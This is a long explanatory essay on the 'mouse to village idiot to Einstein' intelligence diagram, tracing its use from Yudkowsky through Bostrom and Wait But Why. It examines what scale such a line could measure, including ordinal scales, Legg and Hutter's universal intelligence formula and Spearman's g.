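# The intelligence scale from mouse to village idiot to Einstein: what it claims and whether it holds

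## What the diagram shows and where it came from

The diagram is a horizontal line with four labels: a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein. The two human labels almost touch, and the line continues far past Einstein with no more labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used to draw it in lectures and published it in 2008. Other writers and speakers have redrawn it many times since, usually to argue that an AI that reached the level of an ordinary person could soon pass the cleverest person and keep improving.

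"Village idiot" is a dated and imprecise label, and this report uses it only because the diagram does. In *Seq Rerun My Childhood Role Model*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that "idiot" once meant a person with a profound intellectual disability, who would probably rank below the average chimpanzee. Yudkowsky used the phrase more casually, for the low end of the range of people one meets in ordinary life.

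### The three lines of 2008

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains three drawings, all simple enough to copy with a pencil and a ruler.

The everyday scale is a horizontal line with only two labels, "Village Idiot" at the left end and "Einstein" at the right. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence looks this way in daily life because people deal socially only with other people and so never have to place any other kind of mind on the scale. He called this view parochial.

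The wide line has "Mouse" near its left end, then "Chimp", then "Village Idiot" with "Einstein" right beside it, and it continues to the right past them. It has no numbers or tick marks, and Yudkowsky did not name the quantity it measures. This is the drawing that became famous. He put the two people so close together because, he said, their brains have nearly the same design, while a chimpanzee's differs far more from either. He added that a chimpanzee could not tell the village idiot from Einstein, and that our descendants might not see much difference either.

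Yudkowsky credited the observation behind the last drawing to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI. Shulman had noticed that some academics who discussed transhumanism, the project of enhancing people through technology, seemed to have a different scale in mind. That scale has seven evenly spaced labels: mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman, Einstein. The line also continues to the right, but human labels take up most of the labelled part, and the transhuman, an enhanced human of the future, is below Einstein.

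Yudkowsky drew these scales when he lectured on the intelligence explosion, the hypothesis that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would also get better at improving it, and so would improve faster and faster. The essay is more personal. The role model in its title is an imagined superintelligent AI, which Yudkowsky had taken as his ideal instead of any human scientist. He uses the wide line to make Einstein look small, and he advises readers to aim higher than people who have actually lived.

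### Hofstadter's objection

The wide line is at least two years older than the essay. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, objected to it at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of machines smarter than people. As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hofstadter thought the village idiot and Einstein shouldn't be side by side, and that Einstein should be "way off on the right."

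Yudkowsky wrote that he was speechless, especially because Hofstadter was one of his childhood heroes. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. At twelve he had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and he expected to find that sort of thing towards the right of the scale. His other candidates came from novels, including Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which started from "I think therefore I am" and deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone had connected its data banks. He admitted that he was generalising from fictional evidence, which he called a fallacy, but argued that reading science fiction at least keeps people from assuming that humans have always existed and always will.

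Several readers took Hofstadter's side in the comments on Overcoming Bias, the blog that first carried the essay. One argued that if intelligence means a general ability to learn, understand and solve problems, then Einstein could solve many times more problems than the village idiot. This reader thought the village idiot probably belonged closer to the chimpanzee than to Einstein, even on a logarithmic scale. Another said that nearly everyone picks up a native language, a sense of what other people want and a rough feel for how objects move without instruction, but that people differ enormously in deliberate, conscious reasoning. This commenter suggested that Einstein might be further from the village idiot in that kind of reasoning than the drawing implies. A third reader wondered whether Hofstadter had misread the picture. The line changed from solid to dotted at one point, which is a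 common way of marking where data end and projection begins, and he may have thought that the last real mind belonged where the line changed.

Anna Salamon, who later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, asked in the same thread whether the line measured the design effort needed to build each mind or what each mind can accomplish. She found the tiny human gap obvious only for design effort. Yudkowsky granted that it was less obvious for accomplishment, though he doubted that the two scales would differ as much as the commenters thought. He replied that anyone can make the gap between the village idiot and Einstein as large as they like by choosing a scale such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He cared whether a scale that seemed natural from some non-human standpoint would set Einstein so far apart.

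Yudkowsky wanted his line to show whatever it is in a mind that produces achievements, and he said that he was not trying to rank the achievements themselves. Suppose two identical Einsteins have the same education up to the age of 23, and then one goes into a lunatic asylum while the other is free to do physics and write letters. A chart of historical achievements would put them far apart, but they would share a point on Yudkowsky's line.

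### How later versions changed the picture

By 2011 the comparison was circulating without the drawing. The online essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* (2011) stated that the difference between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny next to the difference between a village idiot and a mouse. It also argued that nothing special happens at the human level. Its reason was that human intelligence stopped where it did because of accidents such as how slowly neurons fire and how large a skull can fit through a primate's birth canal, neither of which limits a machine.

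The version most people know comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, which includes a figure labelled a "less anthropomorphic scale". Bostrom wrote that the gap between a dumb and a clever person looks large to us, "yet in a less parochial view the two have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in the online library organism.earth). The word "parochial" also comes from Yudkowsky. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, noted that Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky, and described the comparison as a claim that the distance from village idiot to Einstein is likely to be smaller than the distance from Einstein to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's brain argument had concerned a different gap, the one between the chimpanzee and the village idiot.

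Bostrom also put the picture to work in an argument about speed. A few pages earlier he had proposed that a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into it, which he called optimisation power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he called recalcitrance:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

If a village idiot and Einstein have nearly the same mind, recalcitrance might be low between their two levels, meaning that a machine as intelligent as the first could be improved to match the second with little work. Brundage reported that Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise in machine intelligence but wanted readers to take a fast or moderate one seriously.

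Superintelligence lies at the far right of Bostrom's line. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. The definition in common use is the one in the 2014 book, which the interview *Letter from Utopia* repeats: an intellect that performs far above humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Both definitions refer to many fields, and neither mentions a line or a single quantity that a superintelligence would have more of.

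In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom used the labels as milestones in the development of AI. Most people, he said according to the transcript on the subtitling site Amara, imagine the village idiot at one end and "far over at the other side" Einstein or the theoretical physicist Ed Witten. He then described the picture he considered truer from the standpoint of AI, in a passage quoted at length by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. AI starts at zero. After many years of hard work it reaches the level of a mouse and can get around a cluttered room. After many more years it reaches the level of a chimpanzee, and after still more, that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later", it is beyond Witten. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station," Bostrom said. The space between two labels, which in 2008 had stood for a difference between minds, now stood for the time AI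 would take to get from one to the next.

Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why (2015) brought the idea to a very large audience that January with a two-part essay on AI. *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention* (Kottke, 2015) quotes a passage from the first part, in which an AI at the level of a village idiot has the goal of making itself more intelligent. Once it has improved itself to Einstein's level, the work gets easier and it makes bigger leaps.

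In the second part, Urban replaced the line with a staircase. Animals stand on the lower steps, all of humanity shares one step, and empty steps rise above it. Urban wrote that a machine two steps above people would be only slightly superintelligent, yet people could no more follow its thinking than a chimpanzee can grasp that humans built a skyscraper. To a machine on the second-highest step, people would look like ants. He also described the climb as accelerating. A machine might take years to rise one step from the chimpanzee's, but only hours per step once it was two steps above humans, and by ten steps above them it might jump four steps every second. Because all people share one step, the drawing no longer shows the difference between the village idiot and Einstein, and the gap that Urban called tiny is the one between chimpanzees and humans. He said in a footnote that he placed the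 animals as "a general ballpark" and not from numerical data.

Sam Harris, an American author and podcaster with a doctorate in neuroscience, simplified the picture further in his TED talk *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control over It?* (Harris, 2016). According to the transcript on digitalcast.jp, he used three markers: John von Neumann, the mathematician he offered as perhaps the smartest person who ever lived, then "you and me", and then a chicken. He argued that the spectrum very probably extends much further than people now conceive, so machines could come to occupy parts of it that no person has reached. He didn't say in that passage how close von Neumann is to the rest of us.

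Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, put dates on the two scales in a 2017 post on his blog, Slate Star Codex. Someone using the academics' scale might expect AI to reach the mouse in 2020, the chimpanzee in 2030, an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, an AI that met the first two dates could, for all anyone knows, match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander meant the dates as an illustration, but they show how far readers had come to treat the drawing, which originally had no units, as a forecast.

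Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* reports that Yudkowsky explained the book's central worry to the journalist Ezra Klein by comparing humans to ants whose heap is replaced by a skyscraper. The builders want a skyscraper and are not trying to kill the ants. This comparison doesn't involve the village idiot or Einstein, and it would work equally well if the differences among people were large, because it depends only on a very large gap between people and the machine.

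### Five claims in one picture

The versions differ because the drawing packs together several claims, and each speaker has taken the ones he needed. There are five.

1. One quantity. General intelligence, the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, is a single thing that minds have more or less of.
2. A single order. Take any two minds, whether animal, human or artificial, and either one ranks above the other or they are level.
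3. A narrow human range. The human range is the stretch of the scale between low and top human performance, and it is short compared with the distance from a mouse or a chimpanzee up to its lower end.
4. A fast crossing by AI. The crossing time, which runs from the first AI at low human level on a task to the first AI above the best human, will be brief.
5. Much room above. The headroom, meaning how much better than the best human it is possible to be at a task, is large.

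Some of these claims depend on others. If intelligence is one quantity, minds can be ranked in a single order, as people can by height. But a single order doesn't require a single quantity, because a mind that beats another at every task ranks above it even if the tasks have nothing in common. The claim that the human range is narrow requires more than an order, because it compares the sizes of gaps, and the order of the four labels doesn't determine those sizes.

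The claim that there is much room above human intelligence depends least on the diagram's other claims. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, rejects the idea of a ladder of minds, but someone who agreed with him could still believe that machines will one day far outperform people in virtually every domain. Such machines would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which doesn't require ranking minds along a single line.

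The research project AI Impacts separates two claims that people often treat as one: that human intelligence spans a narrow range, and that AI will cross that range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* first describes the narrow range, then notes that such arguments "sometimes go further" and conclude that little development effort separates a village-idiot AI from an Einstein AI. It holds that the human range is substantial relative to the space below it, and leaves aside the space above. *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, also from AI Impacts, sets out the full argument: human brains are similar, so human intelligence falls in a narrow band, so AI will cross that band "in a blink". It accepts that human brains are very similar but rejects the reasoning that follows.

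In a post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. This scale still measures minds by one quantity and keeps the order of Yudkowsky's drawing, but it drops the claim that the human range is narrow. The village idiot is 150 points below Einstein and only 30 above the chimpanzee. Alexander supposed that an AI project needed five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 points. At the same pace, it could need about fifty more to pass Einstein, including nearly forty to get from village idiot to Einstein.

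He then drew a more worrying inference from the same numbers. If evolution raised intelligence so much in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. In that case, intelligence far above Einstein's could be possible, and an AI might cross even a wide human range quickly.

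## What the line could be measuring

The claim that the human range is narrow compares the sizes of gaps, but Yudkowsky's line has no units for comparing them. Some scales have gaps whose sizes can be compared, while others give only an order.

### Why an order is not enough

In 1932 the British Association appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure a human sensation. It debated for seven years without agreeing. The Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in what changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before.

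An ordinal scale gives only an order. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest. The step from 3 to 4 need not be the same increase in hardness as the step from 9 to 10, and any other rising series of numbers would rank the minerals just as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. The only changes that preserve this are multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding a constant, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" means something on it. Celsius has no true zero, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C.

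Comparisons between gaps are meaningful on an interval scale. For example, the gap between 10 and 20 °C is twice the gap between 20 and 25 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 50, 68 and 77, with gaps of 18 and 9, so the first gap is still twice the second.

An ordinal scale fixes the order of the scores but not which gap between them is larger. Suppose a chimpanzee scores 1, an average human 4 and Einstein 6. These numbers are invented, but as in Yudkowsky's drawing, the average human is further from the chimpanzee than from Einstein, by 3 to 2. Squaring the scores gives 1, 16 and 36, which keeps the order but makes the gaps 15 and 20, so Einstein is now further from the average human than the chimpanzee is. If the scale is only ordinal, neither set of numbers is more correct than the other. The same reversal is possible for any three minds in a fixed order, because the top score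 can be moved anywhere above the middle one. On such a scale, Hofstadter could move Einstein "way off on the right" and Yudkowsky could move him back without disagreeing about any fact.

Stevens counted intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they tried to approximate interval scales. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of how schools diagnose learning disabilities, also holds that IQ scores are ordinal at best. The neuroscientist Richard Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, calls them interval scales, but he describes something closer to a ranking. A person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2% of the population but is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. A rise from 100 to 103 is also not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. An IQ score has meaning only in relation to other people of the same age and sex. A chimpanzee has no such score, so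 IQ can't provide the diagram's missing units.

This problem is practical as well as logical. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2012) imagined a test that gives one point for each of three skills, which children learn in a fixed order. The skills might be reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, or they might be literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin. Few people would think the third step worth as much as the first in both cases. Bond and Lang then rescaled real reading scores from American schools without changing the order of any two scores. On one survey's published scale, the average gap between Black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. Some rescalings eliminated this growth, and others doubled it.

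The shape of a growth curve also depends on the scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless minds have a linear order. But an order alone isn't enough, because calling growth exponential means comparing the size of each step with the size of the one before, which requires at least an interval scale. With only an order, the same series of ever-better machines could show steady or explosive growth, depending on which numbers we assign them. Bostrom's equation for the rate of improvement needs a unit for the same reason.

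Bond and Lang list three ways to respond when a scale is only ordinal. The first is to draw only conclusions that hold on every scale that preserves the order. For the diagram, that leaves only the order of the labels. The second is to assume that the underlying ability has a known distribution, such as a bell curve, but a mouse, a chimpanzee and two people are not a sample from any population. The third is to tie the scores to something that already has units, as economists do when they relate test scores to later earnings. Most attempts to defend or attack the diagram's spacing take the third approach.

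### Brain size by ratio and by difference

Scott Alexander tried the encephalization quotient, an animal's brain size divided by the brain size expected for its body size. His figures were 0.5 for a mouse, 2.5 for a chimpanzee and 7.5 for a human. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander wrote that he did not know which comparison to use.

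Counting doublings of the quotient and counting points are both sound arithmetic, because the quotient is a ratio scale of relative brain size. But they give different results when the quotient is used to represent intelligence. If every doubling adds the same amount of intelligence, the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger than the step from chimpanzee to human, at about 2.3 doublings to 1.6. If every point adds the same amount, the second step is two and a half times as large as the first. Choosing between these rules requires an independent measure of intelligence, which is what the quotient was meant to provide.

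The quotient also gives a single figure for all humans, so it can't separate the village idiot from Einstein. To compare individuals, Alexander used brain volume. In a sample of 46 men, the smallest brain was 1,050 cubic centimetres and the largest 1,500, while chimpanzees have between 275 and 500. He took the spread among the men to be about as wide as the gap between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee. This slightly overstates the spread, which is 450 compared with a gap of at least 550, but the men are still much further apart than on a line that puts the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point. He treated volume as a very weak proxy for intelligence, partly because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without making it smaller.

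### Design, evolution, performance and effort

Yudkowsky himself based the spacing on brain design, so the line would measure how much one brain has to change to become another. As evidence, he notes in the text on Read the Sequences that the village idiot and Einstein both have parts such as a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he compares whatever separates them to tweaks to an engine.

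This puts the two people side by side, but it is less clear that it puts the chimpanzee far away. One early reader of the essay copied Yudkowsky's sentence with a mouse in place of the village idiot, and pointed out that the mouse has those parts too. Another noted that chimpanzees share most of our brain architecture. Counting the major parts would therefore put all four labels close together at one end of the line. The famous spacing requires a measure of design that gives great weight to the differences between a chimpanzee and a human, and almost none to those between two humans. Such a measure may exist, but Yudkowsky didn't provide one.

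Even a measure of the distance between brain designs would not be enough to support a forecast about AI. AI Impacts points out that the worst runners are nowhere near as good as the best, although their bodies have nearly identical designs. Its more extreme example is a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a healthy one. That similarity is no reason to think an AI at the first level would be easy to bring up to the second. Distance between brain designs would be a better guide for engineers who started from a program that copied a human brain cell by cell, since they would be modifying the same kind of design. A machine built on other principles may need quite different changes to get from one level of ability to the next.

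The line could also measure evolutionary time, which has proper units and gives yet another spacing. The ancestors of mice and humans split around 80 million years ago, and those of chimpanzees and humans about six or seven million years ago. The village idiot and Einstein belong to the same species. On a line marked in years since the split, the two people touch, as Yudkowsky drew them, but the chimpanzee is close to them and only the mouse is far away.

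The measure is flawed because humans did not evolve from mice. Both lineages have been evolving for the same length of time since they split, so the years measure how distantly the animals are related, not how much natural selection acted on their intelligence. Forecasting AI from those years also requires assuming that what took evolution a long time will take engineers a long time. Evolution may have been slow to produce a physicist because natural selection didn't favor skill at physics. Yudkowsky himself argued that people are adapted to hunting deer and arguing over the meat, and that Einstein did physics with a brain adapted for other purposes. If the assumption is accepted, the short time between chimpanzee and human suggests that this step is easy too, which contradicts the diagram.

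Most people mean task performance when they call one mind smarter than another. Performance on a single task can be measured in excellent units, such as seconds, errors or problems solved, which all have a true zero. Haier reports that the psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted to replace intelligence scores with response times in milliseconds, so that researchers would at last have a ratio scale. But the spacing between performers depends on the task, even between two kinds of running. According to AI Impacts, the fastest runners are twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. It finds no good measure of general cognitive ability that works across different organisms.

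However, a forecast about a single task doesn't need the spacing. The crossing time is measured in years, which are a ratio scale even if chess ratings are not. A short or long crossing is evidence about how AI develops on similar tasks. Using it as evidence about general intelligence requires a further argument that those tasks are representative.

The last candidate is the effort needed to build a machine that performs at a given level. This is close to what Anna Salamon called design effort when she questioned the drawing in 2008. AI Impacts declined to choose a formal unit for this effort and proposed comparing the human range with other ranges, such as mouse to human or rock to mouse. In principle, the unit could be researcher-years or money.

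Of these quantities, effort bears most directly on a forecast. Dividing the remaining effort by the effort people put in each year gives the number of years left. But nobody can know how much work lies between a village-idiot machine and an Einstein machine until both have been built. Anyone who draws the two labels close together on a line of effort is therefore already making a forecast, and can't use the drawing as evidence for it. The time a given amount of effort takes may also change. AI Impacts grants that past crossing times would be a poorer guide if machines began to improve themselves.

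Even if small genetic changes separate the village idiot from Einstein, small changes to a program might not produce the same gain. AI Impacts supports this with an argument about mutation. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so a population always carries some. If they affect thinking, people will differ in how well they think, whether or not a working brain is hard to improve. Breaking a random piece of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would make it better. By the same argument, wide differences among people don't prove that AI will take a long time to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's.

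### A formula for one number

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into an equation that applies to any agent, whether animal, human or machine.

They began with a loop. An agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. Then the agent acts again. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. The environment is the coins and the rule for paying out, and the reward depends on whether the guess was right. Legg and Hutter argued that one can express more or less any game, puzzle or test in this form. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

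Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, described as a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or the probability of each action.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Suppose that the coin game pays 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time and has a V of 0.5, while one that always guesses two heads has 0.25.
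- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has about a millionth.
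- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

The weights are a version of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They also make it possible to give each agent a single score. There are infinitely many environments, so an unweighted total could be infinite and an unweighted average would have no meaning. With the weights, each environment adds at most its own weight, and the weights sum to no more than 1, so each agent's score falls between 0 and 1. Equal differences in score are equal amounts of weighted reward, so the formula supplies the distances that Yudkowsky's line lacks.

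*Universal Intelligence* places several agents on the scale. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight and the machine can do nothing in the others. A very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward ranks above it. At the top is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter had defined earlier, which considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter could not say where a human belongs. They expected a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but since much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses, they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well. No one has used the formula to distinguish the village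 idiot from Einstein, or either of them from a chimpanzee.

No computer could calculate the scores exactly. Finding the shortest program that describes an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run for a very long time without finishing. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that this runs into the halting problem, which is that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and a colleague, Joel Veness, conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the measure is a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and proposed an approximation. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* suggests giving the most weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly instead of those with the shortest descriptions. This weighting would be easier to compute but could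 rank agents in a different order.

The original weighting is not unique either. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and Legg and Hutter's K likewise depends on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there are only two environments. On one reference machine, the first takes 1 bit to describe and the second takes 3, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. Agent A expects rewards of 0.8 and 0.2, and agent B expects 0.2 and 0.8, so A scores 0.425 and B scores 0.2. On another machine, the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 1, so B scores 0.425 and A scores 0.2, even though neither agent's behaviour has changed.

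Legg and Hutter knew of this problem. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, and they expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machines were simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large. It describes an environment in which AIXI's usual first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on the original machine, scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the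 highest possible score. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for which machines count as natural. In 2010 the mathematician Müller tried to single out the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, but no stable answer exists. One could instead require the chosen machine to have a short translation to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

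Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view without the mathematics. They accept a definition of general intelligence much like Legg and Hutter's, but deny that there is any non-arbitrary way to sort and weight all the possible goals and environments. A "Model X" might give some system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different result. They are supported on this point by the theorems, which concern machines chosen to cause trouble and leave open whether the weightings a sensible person might pick would disagree about a chimpanzee and Einstein.

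The weights affect the distances as well as the order. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes other ways to compare agents, objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost all of an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If Einstein's advantage over the village idiot appeared only in the more complex environments, the formula would put the two almost level, as Yudkowsky drew them. If a superintelligence's advantage over Einstein also appeared only in those environments, the formula would put those two almost level as well, and the long empty stretch on the right of the diagram would almost disappear.

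## Whether general intelligence is one quantity in people and in AI

Legg and Hutter had to choose how much each environment should count towards an agent's score. Psychologists instead collect people's scores on many different tests and check whether the scores correlate closely enough for one number to summarise them. To a large extent they do, but psychologists still disagree about what the number stands for.

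### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolboys' marks in several subjects, and their scores on a test of how finely they could tell musical notes apart, all correlated positively with one another. Positive correlations range from just above 0, where one score barely helps to predict the other, to 1, where it predicts the other perfectly. Spearman's highest figure was 0.83, between classics and French, and his lowest was 0.40, between music and telling notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern, which they call the positive manifold, in almost every large collection of mental tests.

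Spearman proposed that each test score depends partly on a general factor common to all tests, which he called g, and partly on something specific to that test. This g is a statistical summary of differences in test scores and is not general intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense.

Factor analysis, the method Spearman invented, estimates how strongly each test depends on the factor. The result is the test's loading, which is the correlation between the test and the factor. If two tests have nothing in common except g, then

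correlation between the tests = loading of the first × loading of the second

Suppose tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation all correlate with one another at 0.5. If a single factor, g, explains these correlations, each one is the product of two tests' loadings on g, so all three loadings are about 0.71. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance (the spread of its scores across people) that g accounts for, which here is half. The other half comes from skills specific to the test and from measurement error.

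Proving the theory wrong almost always takes at least four tests, because three loadings are usually enough to reproduce any three positive correlations. Suppose two verbal tests correlate with each other at 0.7, two number tests also correlate with each other at 0.7, and every verbal test correlates with every number test at 0.4. If g were all the tests had in common, the product of the two 0.7 correlations, which is 0.49, would equal the product of all four loadings. Pairing each verbal test with a different number test and multiplying the two correlations should also give 0.49, but the result is 0.16. One factor is therefore not enough to explain these correlations, even though they are all positive.

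Real collections of tests behave this way too. Eric Turkheimer writes in *The Fundamental Intuition*, published by Cato Unbound, that Spearman himself asked whether one dimension could explain the correlations and found that it could not. Most specialists in mental testing now use a hierarchy, with narrow skills at the bottom, a few broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed above them, and g at the top to explain why the broad abilities correlate.

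### The same correlations without a general ability

Turkheimer, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, argues that positive correlations between tests don't prove that there is a general ability. Even if two abilities are uncorrelated, tests that all require some of both will correlate positively.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had taken this idea much further in 1916. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Say there are 1,000 elements, all equally variable, and each test adds up 500 of them. Any element in one test has an even chance of being in another, so two tests share about 250 elements. Their expected correlation is the number they share divided by the number each uses, which is 250 ÷ 500, or 0.5. As in the earlier example, three such tests therefore have loadings of 0.71 on a single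 factor, which accounts for half of each test's variance. This factor appears even though a person who is strong in one element is no more likely than anyone else to be strong in another.

Adding a fourth test doesn't help tell the two theories apart. If one test draws on a share p of the elements and another on a share q, their expected correlation is √p × √q, so the square roots behave exactly like loadings on g. A high loading would mean only that a test uses many elements. Thomson's model still allows ranking people by the total of their elements, but two people with the same total could have quite different strengths.

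In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that g could arise as children grow up. In their theory, called mutualism, abilities start out unrelated but help one another develop. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary follows more of an arithmetic lesson, and a child who reasons well can guess the meanings of more new words. They adapted their equations from ecology, where species can help one another thrive.

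A simplified case with three abilities gives the familiar figure again. Suppose each ability has its own natural limit, and the limits are equally variable and uncorrelated across people. Each ability finally reaches its own limit plus a fifth of the level that each of the other two has reached. Solving the three equations makes each adult ability proportional to

4 × its own limit + the limits of the other two

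Any two abilities then have a covariance, the part of their variation that they share, of (4 × 1) + (1 × 4) + (1 × 1) = 9 units. Each has a variance of 4² + 1² + 1² = 18 units, so they correlate at 9 ÷ 18 = 0.5. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues found some support for mutualism in two rounds of tests on 785 people aged 14 to 25. People who began with higher scores in either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other.

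Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. It also explains the correlations by the mental processes that tests share, but it doesn't treat these as a random selection. Almost every test needs the processes that control attention and hold information in mind, while far fewer need the ones that handle, say, spatial layouts. Poor attention can also act as a bottleneck. Someone with an excellent sense of space may still fail a spatial puzzle because they lose track of the steps.

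On Spearman's theory, g is a real influence on people's performance. On the other three, it is more like a consumer price index, which usefully summarizes the prices of many goods but doesn't cause them. All four theories can explain the same correlations, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as how abilities change as people grow.

### Thurstone, Gardner and Gould

Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, gave 56 tests to 240 students and reported in 1938 that the scores reflected several separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and memory. His analysis did not include a general factor, g. Both his analysis and Spearman's are possible because a set of correlations does not determine which factors to use.

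Two different descriptions exactly reproduce the correlations among the two verbal and two number tests. In the first, g accounts for 40% of the variance of every test, and a separate verbal or number ability accounts for another 30%. The second replaces g with a correlation of 0.57 between the verbal and number abilities, each of which accounts for 70% of the variance of its own tests. Turkheimer compares the choice to longitude and latitude, which locate every place on a map although other lines would do just as well. Some factor will always account for as much of the overlap between tests as possible, so its existence is not a discovery about the mind.

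The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould built much of *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981) around this point. He accused psychologists of reification, or mistaking a mathematical summary for a thing inside the head. The usual reply is that the separate abilities in the second description still correlate at 0.57, and something has to explain that. Thurstone himself later accepted a general factor at this higher level. Gould was right that the arithmetic doesn't establish a single cause, but choosing different factors still leaves correlations to explain.

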